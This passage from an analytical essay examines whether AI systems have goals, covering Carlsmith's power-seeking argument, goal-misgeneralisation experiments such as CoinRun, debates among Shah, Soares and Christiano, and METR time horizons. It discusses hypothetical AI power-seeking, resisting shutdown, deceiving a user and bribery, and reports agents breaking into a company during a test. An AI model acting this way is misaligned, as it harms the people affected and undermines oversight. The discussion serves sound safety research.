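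No premise includes the claim that a system has a single true goal. The meaning of the last two doesn't depend on describing machines as wanting anything, although the reasons for believing the fifth come partly from the forecasts before it. The third and fourth are more vulnerable to the objection that goal-directedness is observer-relative, because they attribute power-seeking to problems with systems' objectives. Carlsmith also relies on instrumental convergence for these two premises.

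Other versions of the argument make stronger assumptions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists goal-directedness as a precondition and defines it as pursuing goals "consistently over long time periods". Carlsmith doesn't assume that a system's objectives are long-term or stay the same across circumstances. In the review's version of the power-seeking premise, systems also seek power "in order to achieve their goals", so the motive is part of the claim.

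### Close enough to planning

Carlsmith thinks his argument does not depend on the disputed question of whether humans really choose their actions by consulting a model of the world and picking whatever leads to the outcomes they rate highest. Humans do something close enough to this that we can at least sometimes predict their behaviour by supposing that they do it, and he applies the same standard to machines. He writes as though the systems in his argument are *actually* planning because, by his definition, any difference between planning and behaving just like a planner does not affect predictions.

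Carlsmith's definition is very close to Dennett's view of belief. If objectives turn out to be predictive descriptions, his first premise is unaffected, because the definition requires nothing more.

His examples are harder to fit to this standard. He counts the Go program AlphaGo as a planner but not thermostats, forest fires or balls rolling downhill. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, is a planner, even though it carries out complex strategies over long periods. And he says that we may not be able to tell whether a system like the language model GPT-3 plans from its observed outputs. If a system can behave like a planner in every recorded game and still not be one, then planning must involve more than recorded behavior. It could also involve dispositions, since a planner would cope with a map unlike any it had played on, while a system that had only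 learned good habits might not.

Whether an observer finds an agentic planner also depends on where they draw the system's boundary. Carlsmith describes a company that automates the work of its chief executive with several AI systems. One generates plans, another predicts how much money each plan would make, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and another breaks it into tasks. No single system needs to be trying to maximise the company's earnings, but together they plan towards that end. An inspector who examined the systems one at a time could truthfully report that none of them was an agentic planner. But drawing the boundary around the whole arrangement is clearly better for predicting what happens to the company's competitors.

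Carlsmith lists muddiness about these concepts among the most likely ways his argument could mislead. Ngo had already argued that the two obvious ways of making them precise both fail. Utility theory is too permissive, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. The intentional stance yields useful predictions only when the observer already knows which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about other people and familiar machines. Ngo says a theory of agency should settle whether they can extend that knowledge to a neural network with a trillion parameters.

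He adds that neither approach allows for systems that try to achieve something without taking the best actions for it. This objection is too strong, because the measure MacDermott and colleagues published later does allow for a mouse that gets the cheese only 80% of the time. But it handles random mistakes much better than systematic ones.

Ngo concludes that one has to examine a system's cognition. He proposes six abilities that each come in degrees: understanding that one is part of the world, considering many possible plans, choosing between them by their consequences, caring about large and distant effects, working as a unit towards the chosen plan, and adapting it as circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of these. A satellite navigator has a little of the ability to choose plans by their consequences, since it reroutes drivers around traffic. Ngo also considers a stricter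 definition, which requires a system to represent its objective explicitly, but he does not adopt it because he doubts that anyone could say what is explicitly represented in a human brain.

Ngo's list changes what a risk argument has to establish. If the argument depends on whether a system "has goals", a critic can reply that everything does under some description. Most items on the list are instead dispositions, such as considering plans that last several years or dropping plans that stop working. Working as a unit sounds more like a matter of internal structure, but it can also be tested from outside, because a system whose parts worked against each other would sometimes undo its own work.

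### Can a description cause anything?

Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises "specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". If a trading program loses money because it wrongly predicted that a share would rise, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, since its objective was still to make money. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

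This definition can still work if objectives are only predictive descriptions, even though a description of a program doesn't cause the program to do anything. People often give causal explanations of this sort, such as saying that a van tipped over on a bend because its centre of gravity was too high. The centre of gravity isn't a part of the van and doesn't push anything, but the explanation is true because the same van with a lower load would have stayed upright. Similarly, "It took the money because of its objectives" can be true if it means that an equally capable system, trained so that its behaviour fitted the intended goal, would have left the money alone.

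This rescues the causal clause in most cases, but not when two descriptions divide a system differently into objectives and competence. Armstrong and Mindermann's two mice both walk to the cheese. Suppose the cheese's owner had intended the mouse to stay away. The mouse is misaligned if we describe it as wanting the cheese and pursuing it well, but merely incompetent if we describe it as disliking cheese, as the owner hoped, and being very bad at acting on that dislike.

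Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way of attributing behaviour to objectives rather than to other faults, and doubts that the distinction is always deep. If necessary, he says, one could stop talking about alignment and discuss unintended behaviour, or catastrophic behaviour from any source. But he also explains why "catastrophic" is a poor substitute. It takes in disasters that would not grow as power-seeking does, and it leaves out bids for power that are too small to be catastrophic on their own. A better repair would keep the power-seeking and replace only the clause about causes:

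> In some situations it would meet after release, the system would take steps that increase its control over money, computers or people. If someone blocked those steps, it would find others, and more accurate information would not make it stop. Its developers did not intend any of this.

The condition about blocked steps excludes accidents. The condition about information separates bad objectives from bad information by experiment. The trading program would stop losing money if it had better forecasts, while the dishonest employee would use better information to steal more efficiently. The two mice are no longer a problem, because they would respond identically to every such test.

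Some cases are still awkward. Suppose the mopping robot shuts the dog out because it has concluded that its owner wants the dog outside. Telling it otherwise would stop it, so its behaviour doesn't qualify on this wording, although the owner might well say that the robot had the wrong goal. Two observers could disagree about that and still agree that correcting the robot will work, which is what the owner needs to know.

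In a footnote, Carlsmith also sketches a version of the forecast that doesn't mention objectives. In this version, a system has promoted outcomes of a certain type in many complex circumstances, we should expect it to do the same in some new circumstance, and seeking power there would promote such outcomes, so we should expect the system to seek power. He thinks a lot depends on whether the behaviour will carry over. That is plausible if training covered a wide enough range of circumstances, but less so if the developers also selected against every attempt to gain power that they could see. He suspects the argument is stronger if we expect the system to develop something like planning.

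So rewording the argument does not answer Shah's question about why a pattern in past behaviour should continue. That question also exposes a gap in the argument about ten goals. All ten fit the system's behaviour in training, but so do the descriptions "pursues the goal by the methods that training rewarded, and does nothing clever anywhere else" and "pursues the goal but never considers a plan that involves taking control". Neither kind of system would grab more computing power just because it would help achieve the goal. Instrumental convergence may mean that an observer does not have to choose among goals, but the observer still needs some reason to expect that predicting the system from goals will keep working.

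Defenders have some evidence of this kind. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders locked away ramps that were useful mainly to the seekers. Someone could have predicted this by asking what would help each team, without deciding whether the agents wanted anything. But the agents learned this behavior during training, where it earned rewards, and Carlsmith notes that the experimenters seem to have been looking for tool use. The experiment shows that training can teach agents to seize useful objects, but it is much weaker evidence that a system would first start doing so after release.

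### Why people don't rob banks

Thorstad notes that many arguments for Goal Pursuit assume that one can model artificial agents well as having goals and optimising them. He says this may not be obvious, but sets it aside because he thinks Goal Pursuit faces problems even if the assumption is true. He argues that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. For example, money would help him with many things he wants, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

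How damaging this is depends partly on how one describes the person who leaves the bank alone. One could say, with Thorstad, that she wants money but her other goals outweigh it. One could also combine everything she cares about into a single goal. Robbery would not help her achieve that goal, so she would count as an exception to Goal Realization instead. Or one could say that she wants money but has never thought of robbery. Carlsmith, discussing AI systems that skip certain plans, acknowledges that the lines between such descriptions are blurry. An observer can therefore choose which step of the argument fails in her case, but that choice does not change what she does. The descriptions imply different behavior only in new circumstances. For example, if she has never thought of robbery, it might matter a great deal if somebody suggests it.

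Carlsmith answers the general point that people are not very power-hungry by noting how hard it is for them to gain power. Most people will not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People are also held back by rivals of similar ability, by laws and by their consciences. A system that could gain power easily might act more like the person crossing the street. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who infers from human modesty that AI systems would be modest, but it doesn't fully answer Thorstad, whose example already supposes that he would get away with the robbery.

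Other critics say that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will have no such history. Carlsmith answers that his argument relies on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with humans. But he takes seriously the idea that training could produce a system with a bad objective that does not seek power. His example is a program that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A when it should also supply town B. It might plan carefully to supply town A yet never consider hacking into more computers to do so. Such a system would have to understand how power would help and consistently ignore it, which strikes him as "a delicate dance", although he grants that it may prove easy to train. Whether it is easy to train is an empirical question, and the answer does not depend on what anyone calls the program's goal.

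Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires much more than a willingness to take useful things. Thorstad points out that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned on some definitions. To threaten humanity, a system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that feasible amounts of it could outweigh disempowerment. These claims about relative value may look like claims about the system's true values, but they can also be claims about which trades it would accept. In this sense, a system gives too little weight to human disempowerment if it would accept disempowerment in exchange for a modest gain in something else. Nobody can safely offer it that trade, so the evidence has to come from its smaller choices, its internal structure or knowledge of how training works. Several researchers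 have tried to get further with mathematical theorems, but Thorstad argues that the leading theorem does not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme systems, partly because language models understand moral reasons so well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that capable systems will not pursue a badly worded goal at all costs.

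Carlsmith answered this kind of evidence before GPT-4o existed. He expects advanced systems to understand what people want, since that understanding is part of what makes them capable, but he worries that they might not pursue what people want. Suppose developers train an agent to get bananas in an environment where success requires a good understanding of humans. It could learn exactly what people mean by good behaviour and behave well whenever that earns bananas. Asked about the tumours, it would give the same answer as a system that cared about the patients, and the two would act differently only when good behaviour earned no bananas.

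## The coin-seeking game agent: predicting behaviour in new situations

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment much like the one with the mouse that has only ever seen cheese on the right. The researchers trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, varied enough that it couldn't get by on memorised moves, but in every one the coin stood at the far right, next to a wall.

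The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had predicted its moves equally well during training, but only "go right" still predicted them after the coin was moved.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new situation but uses that competence for something other than what training was meant to teach. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

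The agent did pick up many coins by accident, since a coin in a random place is often on the way. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The agent kept moving to the right, past coins, so its misses don't look like failed attempts to get them, as the first figure alone might suggest. The replication suggests that it may have beaten the baseline just by being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

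When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it, and more variation helped further. In a maze game, however, they trained an agent to find cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right, and it kept heading for that corner unless the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. How much variation an agent needs seems to depend on the game and on what varies.

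### Right, or as far as the wall

The agent's behaviour in the test levels fitted the description "go right", but it also fitted "go to the wall at the end". To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through that wall.

| Description | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Wall the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
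| Reach the wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall or comes back to it |
| Go right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Carries on through |
| *What the agent did* | *Ran to the end* | *Usually ran to the end* | *Carried on through, all 114 times* |

The researchers also looked at what the network's two parts had learned. The "actor" chooses the moves, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. In the levels with the permeable wall, they were highest just before the agent passed through it. An observer who took these estimates to be the agent's real goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there. A quantity inside a system can look like a record of what the system wants but be a poor guide to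 its behaviour unless the observer also knows how that quantity affects the system's choices.

People who cite the experiment don't always use the description that the evidence supports. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, uses the coin to explain goal misgeneralisation and says the agent in fact learned to go to the end of the level. The 114 runs count against that if the wall marks the end. This doesn't affect the paper's argument, which requires only an agent that was trained on a correct reward and then left the coin behind.

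Langosco and colleagues also wanted a formal test of whether a failing agent was still pursuing a goal. They compare two explanations of the path it takes. One treats it as an agent heading for some goal, and the other as a device following a fixed rule, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn left". Each explanation is an average over many candidates:

> P(path | agent) = sum over goals of P(path | goal) × prior(goal)
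>
> P(path | device) = sum over rules of P(path | rule) × prior(rule)

On this definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and the first probability is on average higher than the second. When applied to artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that an agent had produced the paths that led straight to where the goal used to be. It gave a probability of about 7% for paths that wandered at random unless they happened to cross a memorised route.

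As with the mouse, the observer has to supply a list of goals, but here the observer also has to supply a list of rules and the prior odds on each. Langosco and colleagues admit that useful priors are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes impossible in complicated environments. Their argument about CoinRun relies on the results of moving the coin and opening the wall, which anyone can check without choosing a prior.

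### Keys nobody needed

Another of their games is closer to the power-seeking argument because it involves a resource. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but in testing there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, and it sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

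This looks like instrumental convergence, but reasoning from goals to useful means would have predicted that an agent wanting open chests would stop collecting keys once it had enough. A habit formed while keys were scarce explains the extra keys better. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that it is difficult to say exactly what unintended goal agents pursue in this game, so the researchers counted keys. No test level had more than three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was giving keys too much weight.

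Language models can show a weaker form of the same attraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time across a map written as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached its destination every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. However, only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and chance could account for part of the 75%, since a wrong move often has to go either towards the key or away from it. On a map with two equally short routes, one with a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached its destination in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same map without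 a key.

Whether this is goal misgeneralisation depends on the definition. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a case only if the system could do the intended task in the new situation but its behaviour there fits some other goal instead of the intended one. GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour in the map without a door doesn't meet this definition, because it reached its destination in 98.9% of runs. Arghal and colleagues call the key a distractor, which seems right. Langosco and colleagues had varied their agent's training to find out where its attraction to the coin came from, but Arghal and colleagues couldn't do the same for the key because they were studying a finished model.

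Shah and colleagues gave an older but clearer example from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then does a sum. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

Their definition takes its idea of a goal from the intentional stance. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the system as performing that task well. The system needs neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it, and the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. So one of the main concepts in arguments about AI risk, as they define it, does not assume that a system has a single true goal.

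### Shah, jbkjr and the laptop

The people who did this work had already argued about what it could support. Jack Koch, who helped train the CoinRun agent, wrote *Grokking the Intentional Stance* under the name jbkjr. Following Dennett, he had argued that being an agent just means behaving in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts. Rohin Shah, whose comment on the essay started the worry about forecasts, mostly agreed, but thought that anyone who accepts this should conclude that "AI risk wasn't actually about agency", since the stance's past successes don't justify the forecast.

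Shah's favourite example is a laptop. Many people with no technical training can best predict a laptop by supposing that it wants something, and several of his relatives talk about theirs that way. Programmers do this much less, because they know how laptops work. A system isn't dangerous just because an observer's best model of it is a goal-seeker. If it were, Shah's relatives should worry that their laptops will take over the world.

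One could reply that danger depends on how capable a goal-seeker the best model describes, and that nobody's best model of a laptop describes a very capable one. This explains why the laptop isn't dangerous, but it leaves the main problem. People who adopt a description only because they have nothing better should become less sure of it as they apply it to stranger situations. The argument instead uses the description's most extreme consequence as a prediction.

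A better answer for a follower of Dennett is that the intentional stance hardly succeeds with the laptop, because nobody can predict when it will crash by assuming that it hates them. But CoinRun raises the same difficulty in a case where the stance does work. Someone who assumed that the agent wanted the coin could have predicted its route through level after level, but could not have learned from that success what the agent would do when the coin was somewhere else.

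jbkjr replied that the stance need not be limited to situations people have already seen. One can require a model of a system's goals to generalise, which means counting the model as good only if its predictions also hold in unfamiliar conditions. To build such a model, one would want it to match the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. That takes further assumptions, for example about the system's architecture and its inductive biases (the tendency of a learning method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well). He presented these assumptions as additions to the stance, which would still define what "agent" means. It was the right foundation, he thought, because people are worried about failures that would look goal-directed to them.

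Shah answered, "Yeah, I agree with all of that." He conceded very little, since he had already accepted the stance as an account of what people mean by agency. Neither of them mentioned that jbkjr's requirement describes a good model without helping anyone recognise one in advance. Nobody can check whether a model generalises until the new situation arrives, so all the evidence before then has to come from the further assumptions.

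### A forecast from training history

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows what such assumptions might look like. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents learned one target, and others learned two, one after the other. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 runs with each pair.

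The basic training did not specify how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Agents later trained on a second target still favoured features of the first.

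Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from an agent's training history alone. Their method gives every colour and shape a value, adds the values up for each object, and simulates how training would change them. In the simplest case, an agent starts with no preferences and trains on one target until its value stops rising. The method then predicts:

> value of a new object = value of the target × (similarity of the new object to the target ÷ similarity of the target to itself)

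The similarities are not obvious in advance, so the method estimates them from the behaviour of many trained agents. Shape usually counted for more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross would tend to prefer a blue cross to a red ring. Brown and Young needed only 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters. A version fitted only to agents with one target also predicted the preferences of agents that had learned two.

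Brown and Young write about what agents value, but someone who denied that the agents valued anything could make the same forecasts from the same 57 numbers. The forecasts are reasonable because similar training has had similar effects on similar agents.

Brown and Young used only one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Langosco and colleagues had run a comparable test years earlier, with a similar kind of network and the same learning algorithm. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape, and a forecast based on the rule that shape counts for more would have been wrong.

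### If agency is in the eye of the beholder

In a later review of jbkjr's essay, Alex Flint praised its account of agency and Shah's objection to it, then asked what anyone should do next. He wrote that even if there is no fact of the matter about whether a system is really an agent, people still face the practical problem of powerful AI. He thought the intentional stance didn't tell them how to deal with that problem, or even how any approach to it could be compatible with that view of agency.

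CoinRun suggests that some precautions don't depend on whether a system really has goals. Langosco and colleagues improved the agent by moving some coins, and they didn't need to decide whether it really wanted to go right. They only needed to know that its behaviour in training left open what it would do when the coin was elsewhere. Similarly, people can monitor a system after release, or limit what it can do in untested conditions, without deciding what it really wants.

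The answer is only partial, because someone has to think of moving the coin. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay the same throughout training without anyone noticing. They imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables for a woman called Alice and her friends before the COVID-19 pandemic. It might go on booking restaurants during the pandemic, and even mislead Alice about the risk of infection to persuade her to go. Its developers could have prevented this with more varied training, but only if they had thought to include a pandemic.

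The reply that harm is harm under any description doesn't help us predict what a system will do. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical programming system that learns to pursue clicks on the button people use to accept its code, and eventually steals billions of dollars to bribe them to click. The theft would be equally bad however we described the system, but we would still need to know how likely it is. Shah and colleagues call the story "quite implausible" as written, although they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

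Showing that training is ambiguous doesn't supply a probability either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a training environment fits both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training *may* produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new situations. Shah and colleagues say that their concept doesn't predict which goal a system will learn, that inductive biases will usually make one goal much more likely, and that many of their examples are little evidence of how common the problem is because they designed those examples to show it.

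A forecast of harm therefore needs grounds that reach beyond the observed cases, such as knowledge of how similar systems generalised, what training covered, or what mechanism produces the behaviour. None of these has to be a fact about which goal a system really has. Descriptions in terms of goals still help people work out what to expect. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of two well-known takeover arguments, gives the example of a rat that has learned to take three steps and press a lever when it hears a note. If someone moves the rat six steps away, a description of its past movements suggests that it will take three steps and press nothing, while a description of it as going for the lever suggests that it will take six steps and press the lever. But the reason to trust the second prediction is what people know about rats.

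The same essay argues that stories of AI takeover depend on more than this kind of flexibility. They rest on the assumption that training will by default produce systems whose preferences about outcomes hold in every context and extend beyond the training task, and that the systems will make plans to satisfy those preferences. CoinRun offers little support for that assumption. When the coin was moved, the agent kept going right and avoiding obstacles, as it had before.

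## Agents that reach a target despite obstacles

The CoinRun agent ignored the coin, but it was good at reaching the right-hand end of a level whatever the obstacles. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, proposed defining wanting by this kind of persistence. By his definition, a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

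His example, which he credits loosely to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But suppose a blender spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. People might then talk about its goals, even if they knew nothing about its insides.

Some people thought that language models had turned out not to want very much, and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking agents would change their minds. Soares replied that AI systems were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their not wanting much. Long tasks keep going wrong in ways nobody foresaw, so a system that switched to a new target after every setback would never finish. To finish, it must be good at getting round problems and turning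 back towards its original target, which is what Soares means by wanting.

Soares had argued elsewhere that, for hard tasks, people can't avoid this by asking a system for a complete plan and carrying it out themselves, because the plan would be far too big. A plan for a biology project would have to cover every possible result of every experiment, and then every result of the experiments that followed. Even a chess program can't list its moves at the start of a game, so someone has to keep running it as the opponent replies.

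Soares added that a system may not pursue the target its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but humans wanted good meals and admiring friends, and eventually they invented birth control. A system that is good at removing obstacles might likewise pursue a target nobody chose, and people trying to switch it off would be an obstacle to reaching that target.

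Soares and Yudkowsky repeat the first of these claims in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 3*, they write that building AIs capable of sufficiently impressive things will tend to make the AIs want things, by which they mean only that an AI "will behave as though it wants things". They are less sure which tasks are impressive enough. In another supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they say that a few simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease. They think a cure for cancer is more likely to need a system that persists past roadblocks, and a cure for ageing more likely still.

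### What the observer still chooses

This definition doesn't depend on inner experience. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that the chess computer Deep Blue didn't play out of a passion for chess. A system also doesn't need to store its goal anywhere, so a huge collection of habits would qualify if it got the system past enough obstacles.

That answers part of a common complaint about the book. The reviewer in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, has no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should attribute preferences to AI when reasoning about it. Soares's definition doesn't depend on whether the AI is sentient, only on whether reasoning about it as though it had preferences gives good predictions.

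An observer still has to choose the outcome, the obstacles and the boundary of the system. The blender's target might be blended apples or just a full jug, and an observer would have to test it with a jug full of stones to find out. The choice of obstacles matters even more. Soares counts a chess program as wanting checkmate to some extent, because it can win however its opponent moves. A critic replied that the program does nothing if somebody tips over the board or refuses to move its pieces for it. Both describe the program's behaviour correctly, since it persists against an opponent's moves but not against these other obstacles.

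Once an observer has specified all three, the claim that a system wants something is a claim about its dispositions that anyone can test. But the tests may not include the obstacles that matter. A system could persistently work around bugs in its code and yet do nothing to stop someone from switching it off. Soares says that the link between long tasks and wanting is almost a tautology, which makes it a weak basis for forecasts. The definition guarantees that a system which finishes long tasks gets past the obstacles in those tasks, but guarantees nothing about other obstacles. Shah's demand for grounds to extrapolate therefore still stands. However, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which is a reason not to assume that such persistence will stay within bounds.

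### Lisbon or Porto

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the best known objection to Soares's argument. Suppose a traveller asks a language model how to get to Lisbon by Friday. The flights are full, so the model suggests a train. The train drivers are on strike, so it suggests a bus. If other software books whatever the model suggests, the traveller will probably reach Lisbon despite the obstacles, and under Soares's definition the model seems to want the traveller to get there. But if the traveller decides to go to Porto instead, the model plans the new trip just as well and makes no attempt to get anyone to Lisbon.

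Christiano's test for whether a system wants X is to ask it for Y instead. A system that wants X in the sense that matters for AI risk would keep pursuing X, while one that is merely good at predicting the consequences of actions would switch to Y. Language models already adapt their plans to obstacles when people ask them to, so by Soares's definition they already want things. Christiano couldn't see what Soares meant by saying that they showed little sign of wanting things.

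Christiano objected mainly to the risk argument that people build on the definition. Arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the idea that people can't control what an AI wants and can't test for it. If "wanting" means only that a system gets past obstacles to whatever the prompt asks for, people can control what it wants by changing the prompt. He thought it was a sleight of hand to say that any system that achieves a long-term goal must by definition have wanted it, and then to say that a system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures. Each claim is plausible under a different meaning of "want", but the argument works only if both claims use the same meaning.

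Christiano expected that an AI system which earned high reward in many different contexts might well come to want things in the worrying sense, either reward itself or something that reliably went with reward in training. He thought this tendency would grow with competence in general and had no special connection with long tasks. He also asked Soares to name a task that AI systems could not do until they wanted things, so that people could check the theory.

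Another participant in the discussion defended Soares by separating the question of whether systems that can do long tasks will want things from the question of whether people will be able to see and control what they want. A system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but it would still want something. On this view, the definition of wanting should not include loss of control.

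This is a sensible way to use the word "want", but it concedes most of what Christiano asked for. An argument that a system is dangerous because it wants something now needs evidence that its target will be hard to change, and success at long tasks doesn't provide that evidence.

One could say that the model first wanted to get the traveller to Lisbon and then acquired a new goal, or that it always wanted to do whatever the latest prompt asked. Both descriptions fit, as with the mopping robot and its taped-over sensor. Whichever description we use, the traveller ends up in Porto, and a system that kept booking buses to Lisbon would be worrying.

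### The model and its scaffold

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To make it into an agent, developers write a scaffold, a program that gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step and reports the result. In the same discussion, someone compared the model to a calculator, which turns inputs into outputs regardless of anything else in the world and remains a calculator even inside a larger system built to achieve some outcome. So an observer may find a tool or an agent depending on whether they include the scaffold in the system.

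A supporter of Christiano's view thought this was good news about the agents of 2023. People wrote the scaffolds that gave those agents their long-term goals, and could read the intermediate goals in the text the model produced as it worked. The model itself, which nobody understood, did not need a long-term goal. Developers could even train it to focus on short-term work. On a six-month project, a reviewer could rate each hour of the model's work by how useful it looked, and the model would then be more likely to aim for the reviewer's approval than for the result six months later.

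This arrangement may not last. The participant who defended Soares expected that more reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it was doing, and developers have since made such training standard for reasoning models. Another argument is that harder problems push developers to leave more of the obstacles to the whole system. The system could then become dangerous even if nobody had ever trained a network with goals about the outside world. The person who presented this argument was trying to state the other side's case, and thought strong forces would work against it.

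For predicting only what the system will do to the outside world, the boundary around the model and scaffold together is clearly the better one, as it was for Carlsmith's automated company. Fixing the system requires knowing where the target comes from. A developer can edit a target written in the scaffold, but has to retrain a model that would pursue the same target in any scaffold. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by putting the same model into a second scaffold with a different goal and checking whether it still pursues the old target. Two people who disagree about which part is "the agent" should still expect the same result.

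### How long a task can a model do?

If Soares's argument is right, AI systems should become more persistent as they get better at long tasks, and they have got much better at such tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this ability with "time horizons". In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

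Horizons have grown a great deal since then. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the software industry, fits a trend to METR's figures, excluding models with horizons above 16 hours, as METR's rule requires. It also explains that a 16-hour horizon means a model can do tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and warns against the common misreading that the model can work unattended for that long.

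A time horizon measures capability on a particular set of tasks, now 228 according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Of these, only adapting to mistakes is much like what Soares calls wanting, and the horizon doesn't measure it separately.

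Two agents can have the same 50% horizon even if one is more persistent. The title of *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a model in which an agent has the same small chance of ruining a task for each minute the task would take a human. A chance of about 0.63% per minute gives a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. One agent could reach that figure by making a mistake in 0.63% of minutes and never recovering. Another could reach it by making twice as many mistakes and recovering from half of them.

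The horizon also leaves Christiano's question open, because it measures how often a model reaches the target it was given, not what the model would do if someone changed the target halfway through.

### Models that could try harder

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability. Rohin Shah was one of the team. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal, and they score it like this:

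> goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the model's own abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower, and choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. If the model is skilled enough to average 17 cm but only manages 16, it scores 0.5. A less skilled model that also manages 16 cm scores 1, because that is the best it can do.

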